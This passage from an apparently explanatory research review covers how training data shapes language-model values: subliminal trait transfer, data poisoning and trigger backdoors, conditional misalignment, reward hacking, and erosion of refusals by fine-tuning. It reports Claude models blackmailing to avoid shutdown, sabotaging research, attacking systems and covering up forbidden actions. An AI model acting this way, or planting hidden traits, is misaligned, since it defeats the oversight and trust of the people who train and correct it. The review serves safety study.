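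The scores of both copies also rose between the second and third rows, although none of the new examples concerned animals, so general skill at answering questions must account for some of the score. In a cleaner comparison, a model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7%, while a control model trained in the same way on documents about urban density scored 44.8%. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate toward people, even though they never mentioned people, and that effect persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. This is weak evidence because the test had only 15 questions, but it suggests that a value can spread beyond the cases in the training data.

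These results seem to conflict with the persistence that Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, since they added their documents to a model that had already been through post-training. The amount of text could also explain it, since Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens.

When the researchers gave the same template to three AI models, the documents from Gemini produced a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for those from Grok 4 Fast. Each figure may rest on a single training run. If the differences hold up, the choice of model to write the documents matters a good deal, even when the developer fixes the message in advance.

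### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has used similar methods on its commercial models. In tests, some models from the earlier Claude 4 generation chose to blackmail an engineer in a fictional company to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they reduced this kind of behavior. Their main tests were three scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

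The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation. Misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to take ethics seriously, and removed the instruction before training. These responses also resisted the temptation, but more of them explained why. Training on them cut misbehavior to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%.

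Three million tokens of ethical advice, about the length of 30 books, worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In the advice data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for help, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. The assistant never has to resist a temptation itself or use any tools. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated audit of its behavior, while the test-like data mainly improved scores on the tests it resembled. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

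The third approach used documents, as in the pretraining experiments. Some discussed Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how the model should act and why. Others were stories about AI characters who behave admirably, with descriptions of their reasoning and state of mind. None of the documents was about blackmail, but training on both kinds together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments. Stories had done little to improve the much smaller models in *Alignment Pretraining*. The difference may be due to model size or to how fully the stories explain the character's reasons, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what makes a story work.

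The improvement from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. But Anthropic trained on tasks that rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI trained on mathematics, code and reasoning. A value may last when later training reinforces it and fade when later training is unrelated to it. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two companies also used different models and documents. Neither company rewarded its model for acting against the value.

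Even the successful cases had gaps. After training on the constitution, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, which suggests they hadn't fully taken on the character it describes. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI another name.

Anthropic's later assessment is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not the result of a controlled experiment. The update appeared in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and mentions that Claude had by then attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. The two accounts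 are compatible, since *Teaching Claude Why* also reports training that improved a test score and little else. Its best results come from methods that the team selected after trying many, so they shouldn't be taken as typical.

People contributed more to this work than the authorship of the training text suggests. Claude drafted the dilemmas, answered them and then rewrote its answers to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehavior on the tests was 19% instead of about 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 did the rewriting, though it had misbehaved in 22% of tests before the training. It was evidently better at editing answers to fit a written standard than at behaving according to one. A company could therefore keep a fairly short statement of values under human control and let an AI model expand it into millions of tokens, provided the expansion introduced no other values.

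### Traits that no reader can see

That condition may be hard to check. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loves owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. The same thing happened when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning.

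The effect appears mainly when the teacher and the student start out as the same model. To see why, Blank and colleagues looked at how the instruction changes the teacher's activations. They averaged the change over many requests:

v = average over x of [ h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

Here x is a request for numbers, h is the list of activations, and v is a direction like those researchers have used to steer models toward a toxic persona. Adding v to the model's activations, without any instruction, had much the same effect as telling the model to love the animal.

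Shifting the activations in the direction v makes the model talk about owls, but it also slightly changes unrelated outputs. For example, it might raise the probability of "7" after "31, 12" from 10% to 11%. Nobody could notice this in a list of numbers, and a filter for words about owls wouldn't remove it. But training on thousands of such lists pushes the student to reproduce many small shifts like this one. If the student is the same model as the teacher, moving its activations toward v reproduces them all together, and also makes it love owls. In a different model, the direction for owls affects numbers differently, so training on the lists doesn't move the activations toward it.

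The experiments mostly support this. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students no longer picked up the trait. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference. Steering one model with its own version of the trait didn't help it predict numbers that a different model had written under the same trait.

The effect has limits. Of the 16 animals tested, there were four that researchers could not steer a model to prefer, and a preference for those four didn't pass to the student either. In three open models, the preference transferred only when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. The teacher also wrote all of the student's fine-tuning data, so these experiments don't show what a small share could do or how well the effect survives mixing with other data.

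But the effect isn't limited to numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new kinds of task. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales appeared in nearly all of the student's answers, but a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all. The paper also proposes a way to detect and block hidden traits. The change in the student can affect images as well as text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on number sequences as the part of an image generator that interprets the prompt, and the generator drew the student's favorite animal more often.

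Most of these experiments concern favorite animals, so they apply to values only by analogy. But Cloud and colleagues also found direct evidence that misalignment can pass from teacher to student through filtered number sequences and step-by-step reasoning. The same mechanism may be involved, because the toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found also corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. A teacher with a hidden flaw could therefore pass it on through text that every reader would approve.

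Subliminal learning requires a shared starting model, which limits where it could happen. Six unrelated models wrote the documents for *Alignment Pretraining*, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain its results. A new model trained from random starting parameters should also be fairly safe from picking up its predecessor's traits this way. The risk is greatest in post-training, where developers often have a model write examples for another version of itself. In some of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice used to train Claude Sonnet 4. Human writing also carries its authors' opinions and habits, but it can't pass on traits through subliminal learning because a person shares no starting parameters with the model.

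## Does adding good data dilute bad data?

If AI-written text can carry a trait that no reader would notice, developers can't rely on filtering to remove it. They could instead add good text and hope it outweighs the bad. Researchers have tested this by adding clean data, meaning examples that don't show the unwanted behavior. In some experiments the clean data had no effect. In others it weakened the behavior, though sometimes only on ordinary questions, and in a few it made the behavior much stronger.

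### When clean data helps

Backdoors like those Souly and colleagues studied are the standard example of good data failing to dilute bad data. The number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor stayed nearly constant regardless of the amount of clean text, none of which contained the trigger.

Clean data can have more effect when it covers the same material as the bad data. Subliminal learning seems easy to disrupt in this way. According to Clarke and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that it nearly stopped when an unbiased teacher wrote 25% of the student's data, even though a biased teacher wrote the rest. The result concerns hidden biases passed on through a very faint signal, so it applies to values only by analogy.

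Older work on preference data also suggested that good data can dilute a small amount of poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that an attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the comparisons before a trigger word reliably made the finished model give harmful answers, although 0.5% was enough to corrupt the reward model. They varied the share within one dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, so the threshold could equally be a fixed number of mislabeled comparisons, about 2,100, rather than a percentage.

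In a side experiment, Clarke and colleagues measured how dilution affects misalignment, which is closely related to values. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. Afterward, 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they added 30,000 ordinary instruction examples to the same 1,500, the rate fell to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%.

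Dilution doesn't always work so well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing unrelated chat data with bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly, and that the subject of the advice mattered far more than the mixing. Clarke and colleagues may have got a better result because they used twenty clean examples for every bad one.

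### Misalignment that needs a cue

These tests used ordinary questions, and a model can pass them while still behaving badly elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues showed this in April 2026 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and the insecure code that first revealed emergent misalignment. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, 22.3% of the answers under that instruction were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 31.2%.

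They call this conditional misalignment. Under this narrow condition, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and lied about subjects unrelated to code. A less exact cue, a note saying that the user was a professional Python programmer, also raised misalignment, though by less. The pattern also appeared in a DeepSeek model, and with bad security advice in place of code. There the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which a real user could easily make.

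Dilution had surprisingly little effect on the model's behavior when the cue was present. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding instruction only from 22.3% to 25.0%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad data changes a model in two ways, by shifting its general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to certain contexts. Without dilution, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions and 65% of questions that evoked coding. Ordinary conversation counteracts the general shift because it gives the model examples of how to answer ordinary questions. It presumably contains few requests that look like the coding tasks, so it can do little about the tendencies tied to coding.

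When ordinary conversations made up only 10% of the training mix, they kept GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions almost entirely aligned. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to anchor a model with a small share of good data, but the conversations had little effect outside the kind of situation they covered.

The same gap can remain even when the clean data is very similar to the bad data. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. It also behaved well when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned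 when the question specified the maritime industry.

The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary versions even with 10% poisonous recipes. The training data contained no safe fish recipes, so poisonous recipes were a fifth of the whole set but all of the text about cooking fish. The result therefore fits the idea that a source's influence depends on its share of the text on the same subject. The researchers didn't test whether adding safe fish recipes would have broken the link.

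Very few examples can produce this kind of split. In an experiment that Dubiński's team built on, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched details of Hitler's life, such as his favorite composer. The 90 pairs made up about 3% of the data and shared an unusual formatting instruction. The model behaved normally until a prompt included that instruction, when it took on the persona and became broadly misaligned. When Betley's team trained a model on the 90 pairs alone, the persona also appeared without the instruction, according to Clarke and colleagues. The model seems to have learned from the ordinary examples to limit the persona to prompts with the instruction.

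However, clean data may not be needed to confine misalignment to requests that contain a cue. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open models on only bad medical advice. Every training request included an instruction to put the answer between two markers. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the instruction and at most 1% of the time without it. Adding good medical advice without the instruction made little difference. The separation was weaker with financial advice, where up to 16% of answers were misaligned without the instruction.

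Saxena concludes that the cue alone is enough to contain the misalignment. But all three models had already seen many good answers without the cue during post-training, which could have had the same effect as adding clean data. The learning rate matters too. When Clarke and colleagues trained on bad advice with a distinctive instruction and no clean data, the behavior became partly tied to the instruction at a low learning rate but not at a higher one.

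### Good data added afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also tried putting the good data last, training GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding instruction, about ten times the rate on ordinary questions.

The paper presents this as a failure of the repair, but 0.41% is very small. The team asked eight questions 100 times each in each of three training runs, so only about ten of the 2,400 answers were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave none. Training on good examples afterwards evidently worked far better than mixing them with the bad ones, which left more than a fifth of the answers under the cue misaligned. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 good examples to repair a similar model, judging by its answers to ordinary questions.

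Other evidence makes the bad behavior that remains look more worrying. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave safety training in chat-like conversations to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The misalignment disappeared from chat tests, but when the models worked as agents, up to 70% of it remained on some tests. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, reports that reinforcement learning on unpoisoned data can also make a planted behavior common after it had almost never appeared.

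### When clean data makes things worse

In all these cases, the bad data affected the model on its own, and clean data at most limited the contexts in which the effect appeared. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues described cases in which bad data had almost no effect until they added clean data. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscience in which a remedy supposedly gets stronger as it is diluted.

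Their main experiment used subliminal learning. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, so its answers were all numbers and contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, and it never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. They trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for users with other names or none. This copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

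The extra training time doesn't explain the difference. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the big mixture still produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists produced at most 4%. When the team varied the poisoned share of a fixed total of 30,000 lists, German was absent at the lowest and highest shares and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A second set of runs gave 36.7% for the same mix, so the height of the peak is uncertain, but the rise and fall appeared both times.

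The team found a similar pattern with misalignment, which bears more directly on values than answering in German does. They trained a teacher to seek power when the user was called Michael and behave normally otherwise, then had it write number lists. Students trained on 300,000 of the lists it wrote for Michael gave him misaligned answers 13.5% of the time, and other users about as often. When the training set also included lists the same teacher wrote for other users, the rate for Michael reached 74.6%. About 2,000 poisoned lists among 300,000, or 0.67%, were enough to raise his rate above everyone else's in every run. These are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they overstate what an average finished model would do.

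The effect also appears without subliminal learning. Another experiment used examples of reward hacking, or satisfying the letter of a test while ignoring its purpose. In one example, the assistant was asked for a definition that would be graded by its density of technical terms, and it just listed technical terms. Each bad example came with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that permits the bad behavior during training so that the model won't learn to do it unasked. Here the instruction was that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on 970 such examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before this training. Replacing 80% of the examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks raised the rate to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

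Removing four fifths of the bad data more than doubled the bad behavior when the cue was present. The increase is modest and comes from one small model. Still, someone who tested the bad examples by themselves would have concluded they were nearly harmless.

### The conditions for the effect

The bad data has to contain a trigger that the clean data lacks. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every prompt in the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

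The clean data also has to resemble the bad data to have this effect. When general instruction examples replaced all the clean number lists, the model produced no German. When they replaced half the lists, the rate of German fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers in the examples. In the reward hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 15.7% with added clean answers to the same kind of task, 9.7% with a general instruction dataset, and 6.0% with math problems, which is no more than the bad data caused alone.

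Finally, the poisoned lists had an effect only above a minimum number. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced German in 18% of answers to Michael, and 1,500 produced it in 70%. Near the minimum, adding clean lists did weaken the effect. With 500 poisoned lists and 50,000 clean ones, German peaked at 16% in both runs, but with 200,000 clean ones it never rose above 2%.

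The minimum seems to depend on batch size. When the team used small batches, 500 poisoned lists had no effect, even though the model took more training steps. The student began to learn at about one poisoned list per batch. Souly and colleagues found instead that the model needed more poisoned documents in total when each batch contained more of them. Gibberish is a much stronger signal than a slight slant in a list of numbers, which may be why it still works when spread thinly.

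### A formula for the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned list comes from a request that both asks for a list to be continued and includes the name Michael. Either feature could explain the slant in the numbers, but the task is easier to link to the slant because it affects everything about the response, while the name is one small detail. A student trained only on poisoned lists therefore connects the slant with writing number lists. The researchers don't see this in their tests because they use chat questions that don't ask for lists. The clean lists show the same task without the slant, which leaves only the name to explain it.

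To turn this into a formula, let the full trait have size 1. The student attributes an amount T to the task and an amount M to the name Michael, and leaves the rest unlearned. Training looks for the T and M that make this total as small as possible:

n_p(1 − T − M)² + q·n_c·T² + a·T² + c·M²

n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The first term is the error from failing to show the trait on poisoned examples, and the second is the error from showing it on clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned data except for the trigger. The last two terms penalize changes to the original model. The constant c is much larger than a, because learning a strong response to just a name takes a bigger change than adjusting how the model does the task.

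The value of M that minimizes the total is the share of the trait that appears when a chat prompt contains the trigger. Clarke and colleagues call it L:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

In the denominator, the 1 stands for the part of the trait attributed to the trigger. The term c/n_p is the unlearned part relative to the trigger's part, and it shrinks as the number of poisoned examples grows. The term c/(a + q·n_c) is the part attributed to the task, and it shrinks as the number of similar clean examples grows.

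For illustration, the researchers set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With q = 1, the formula divides the trait as follows.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Attributed to trigger (L) | Attributed to task | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 | less than 0.01 | 0.75 |

In the first row, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples cuts c/a to about 0.015 and raises L to 1/1.315, or about 0.76. With only 500 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 3, so L can't rise above 0.25 however much clean data is added. If the behavior appears only above some level of L, this limit would explain the minimum count of poisoned examples.

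If q is 0, clean data has no effect and L stays at 0.03. But a slight resemblance can matter when there is a lot of clean data. With q at 0.01, 5,000 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones give an L of about 0.37.

Measurements of two students' activations support the explanation. The researchers found the direction in which the instruction to speak German moves the model's activations. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, activations had moved 100 units in that direction for Michael and 51 for the other names. In a student trained on the mixture, they had moved 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for the other names.

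Some of the formula's predictions are wrong. It predicts that poisoned data alone can never have much effect, but another small model, Gemma, learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones, and from 200,000 it answered Michael in German every time. With the constants above, the formula also gives an L of 0.97 for 950,000 poisoned lists and 50,000 clean ones. But in runs on a million lists, the trigger rarely worked when 95% or more were poisoned and worked best at about 2% to 50%, although training was close to unstable at high shares. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it is safer to use it to predict the direction of an effect than its size.

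### Mixing human and AI text

None of these experiments contrasted human-written text with AI-written text, and most used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so we can only infer what they mean for the corpora that developers now build. The parallel is still close enough to be worrying. Human and AI text differ in vocabulary, layout and habits, such as the "Good luck!" that ended so many of the K2 programming exercises. If the AI text carries an unwanted trait and the human text doesn't, the marks of AI writing could act as a trigger. The model might then learn to behave differently in contexts that look human-written and contexts that look AI-written.

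In that case, human data would limit where the trait appears but not remove it. Developers might miss this if people wrote most of their test questions. The trait would be most likely to appear when the model reads other models' output or works on a long task where it wrote most of the text itself. AI agents spend much of their time in these contexts, where people watch them less closely.

The same reasoning applies to the values that human data is supposed to anchor. Essays about honesty might make a model honest when it writes about ethics but do little for its honesty when it reports software test results. The conversations that kept GPT-4o well behaved on ordinary questions had the same limitation.

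How likely this is depends on the proportions. Homeopathic learning was strongest when poisoned examples were a minority or about half of the data, so it may not occur in a corpus that is 99% AI-written. But if nearly all the text carried the trait, the model could learn it as its normal behavior, which would be worse but easier to detect.

Developers could try to make the two sources harder to tell apart. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data, but they haven't tested this. Based on the recipe experiment, developers could instead place human-approved examples inside the formats and tasks that AI text dominates, including code, tool use and long agent sessions. A small human collection would then have to cover many more kinds of situations, with fewer examples for each.

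## Does later training erase what a small dataset taught?

Later training can weaken what a model learned from a small dataset, even one that covers the right situations. Developers often fine-tune a finished model again for coding, customer service or another use, with data that has little to do with values. A hundred such examples can undo some effects of small datasets, while other effects last through several stages of training. One explanation for the losses is elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return toward its pretraining behavior when developers train it further.

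### Training as compression

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) derive elasticity from the link between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text takes to store. They treat a finished model as a program that compresses all its training data together, including the alignment examples, so each dataset counts in proportion to its size.

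Their theorem involves three datasets. D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller disturbance, such as a later round of fine-tuning. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

The vertical bars stand for a dataset's size, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". As the disturbance grows, the fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

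With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 10 million tokens of alignment data, the ratio k is a million. Ignoring the constant, a disturbance that changed the fit to the alignment data by 0.1 bits per token would change the fit to the pretraining data by a ten-millionth of a bit per token.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the stiffer one stretches less. In their version,

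F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

where ΔKLᵢ is the change in the distance between the model's predictions and dataset i. The size of the dataset plays the part of the spring's stiffness, so the shift in fit is inversely proportional to size.

A simple case shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose a million pretraining texts answer a request one way and a single alignment example answers it another. The prediction that best fits all these texts gives the second answer a probability of about one in a million. Adding one more text of the first kind lowers the log probability of the second answer by about a millionth and raises that of the first by about a trillionth.

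The same case also shows a weakness in the theory, which implies that the model would almost never give the aligned answer, even before the disturbance. Real chat models refuse most harmful requests, although their safety data is tiny next to their pretraining data, because the safety data came last and acted directly on the parameters. A theory that treats all the data as compressed together doesn't account for the order of training, the learning rate or the number of times a model sees each example.

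The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their patterns follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation. They also define γ as a constant minus the compressed length, so a rise should mean a better fit, but they interpret a rise as a worse fit. This doesn't affect the ratio, but it means the direction of the change has to be determined by experiment.

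### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that a model moves back toward its pretraining behavior more easily than away from it. They fine-tuned Llama models of 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters and saved each at three points. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied widely. The smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. This evidence is indirect because the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are.

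The second prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly aligned model falls back faster when later training opposes that alignment. The team fine-tuned two models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more safe or positive examples started out better, but dropped faster and ended up worse. The decline slowed after the initial drop. The effect was stronger in larger models and models with more pretraining. The safety experiments directly test one value, refusing to help with harm, but the film review results are relevant to values only by analogy.

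Training on opposite examples would change a model's behavior even without any pull from pretraining. Extra positive training left the models worse in the end, which is more telling evidence of such a pull.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found a similar rebound in newer models, using 8,192 examples per stage. The models quickly returned to their starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. The rebound also occurred in the other direction. Models that had become broadly misaligned from training on bad advice recovered within a few steps of training on good advice.

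They explain this without a special role for pretraining. In the simplest version of their formula,

rebound = −s · Σaᵢ² + (1 − s) · Σbⱼ²

Here s is the probability that the model's answer will be aligned. Each a is the probability of a possible next token given that the answer will be aligned, and each b is the same for a misaligned answer. A negative result means a push away from alignment. Suppose s is 0.9 and misaligned answers are so varied that the second sum is close to zero. The rebound is then −0.9 if every refusal starts with the same word, and −0.09 if refusals start with ten equally likely words. The formula depends only on the model's current state, so a firmly misaligned model gets pushed back in the same way.

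To test the role of variety, Huang and colleagues taught models to refuse using one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary written refusals, or refusals rewritten in ten styles. The less varied the refusals, the faster later training eroded them, even when the later data was ordinary instructions. The experiments are consistent with the formula but don't prove it, because the researchers couldn't measure the forces directly in models of this size. The practical lesson for a small human collection is still to express the same value in many different ways.

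Rebound also didn't return the models to their original state. Huang and colleagues compared models that behaved alike but had different training histories. A Gemma model that had never had safety training gave the tokens of the safe answers a typical probability of 25%. Another that had gone through 1,024 steps of safety training and then lost the effect gave them 35%. Models that had had longer safety training also relearned faster. Huang and colleagues point out that elasticity alone doesn't explain these differences.

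### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on common instruction datasets such as Alpaca, even with no harmful intent, made Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to comply with harmful requests. A handful of hostile examples can increase compliance even more.

More recently, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples from Alpaca, going through them five times. In some runs they updated all the model's parameters. In others they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

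| Fine-tuning | Harmful requests answered | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all parameters | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all parameters | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training on a hundred harmless Alpaca examples removed most of the model's refusals. Extra safety training beforehand gave limited protection. After training on 256 additional safety examples, the model refused every test request, but training on the hundred Alpaca examples then raised its compliance to 85.7%. With about 10,000 safety examples, compliance still reached 59.6%.

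The general knowledge scores in the last column don't fit elasticity very well. General knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so the theorem implies that these scores should hardly change. Yet they fell by almost 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 they were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues describe the early loss as mild compared with the loss of refusals, but it suggests that their full-parameter training was harsh enough to do general damage. With LoRA, 100 examples harmed neither general knowledge nor refusals.

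Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss from fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset, the model gave unsafe answers to 16% of harmful prompts. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and similar settings reduced this rate to 4.6% without making the model less useful. Keeping a running average of the parameters, which holds the model closer to its starting point, reduced it to about 3%. They counted an answer as safe if it contained certain refusal phrases, a crude test but one they used throughout the comparison.

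The choice of dataset mattered too. After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from a collection called ORCA, the model gave unsafe answers to only 0.19% of the prompts, compared with 18.5% after fine-tuning on about the same number of Alpaca examples. Neither dataset was meant to affect safety, and the number of examples can't explain the difference.

To find the examples responsible, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ranked Dolly's examples by how strongly each would change the model's parameters, and trained on 3,000 at a time. A Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the highest-ranked examples, but only to 5.8% after training on middle-ranked ones. The highest-ranked examples were mostly short-answer tasks, where the dataset's answer is a word or two and a chat model would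 usually write a paragraph.

Bach and colleagues also found some support for elasticity. Models trained on the strong examples ended up closer to the pretrained model's predictions than models trained on the middling ones. But individual examples correlated only modestly with movement in that direction in the last layer (0.18 to 0.41), and not at all in the middle layers. A model may tend to drift back toward its pretrained behavior, but how far it drifts depends largely on the examples and the training settings.

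### Overridden or erased?

The lost refusals are easy to restore. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues restored them completely with ten safety examples. After training on 5,000, they did so with 50. In the model that had seen about 10,000 safety examples, starting each answer with an apology cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training.

They also measured which words each layer of the model favored. In the damaged model, support for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but support for compliant words grew earlier and ended up higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 97% of the preference for refusing, but a large effect is expected there because the model computes its next token directly from that layer. The speed of the recovery is better evidence that the model still recognized harmful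 requests. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior within a model without erasing it.

This changes what "forgetting" means for a small dataset. Its lesson can stop affecting behavior and still be there for later training to reactivate.

### How stated values change during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked values beyond refusing harmful requests, including positions on immigration, abortion and climate change. They took 550 questions on 11 topics from a collection written by people in 75 countries. At many points in post-training, they had each model answer every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance. The measure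 is direct, but it covers only what models say in short answers.

Fine-tuning changed these stances early and sometimes by a lot. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model became 15 points more supportive when trained on Alpaca instead. Each model shifted in the same direction as its training data leaned, with 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive.

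Both datasets contain AI-written answers and are meant to teach models to follow instructions, but models trained on them also picked up political stances. Synthetic data can evidently set a model's stated values without anyone intending it.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization, using two popular datasets and three algorithms. The models' stances mostly stayed where fine-tuning had put them. One algorithm made a model 27 points more supportive on climate change, a bigger shift than Alpaca had caused on immigration, but most changes were much smaller.

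The team traced this stability to the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. Direct preference optimization shows why that matters. It tries to increase this difference:

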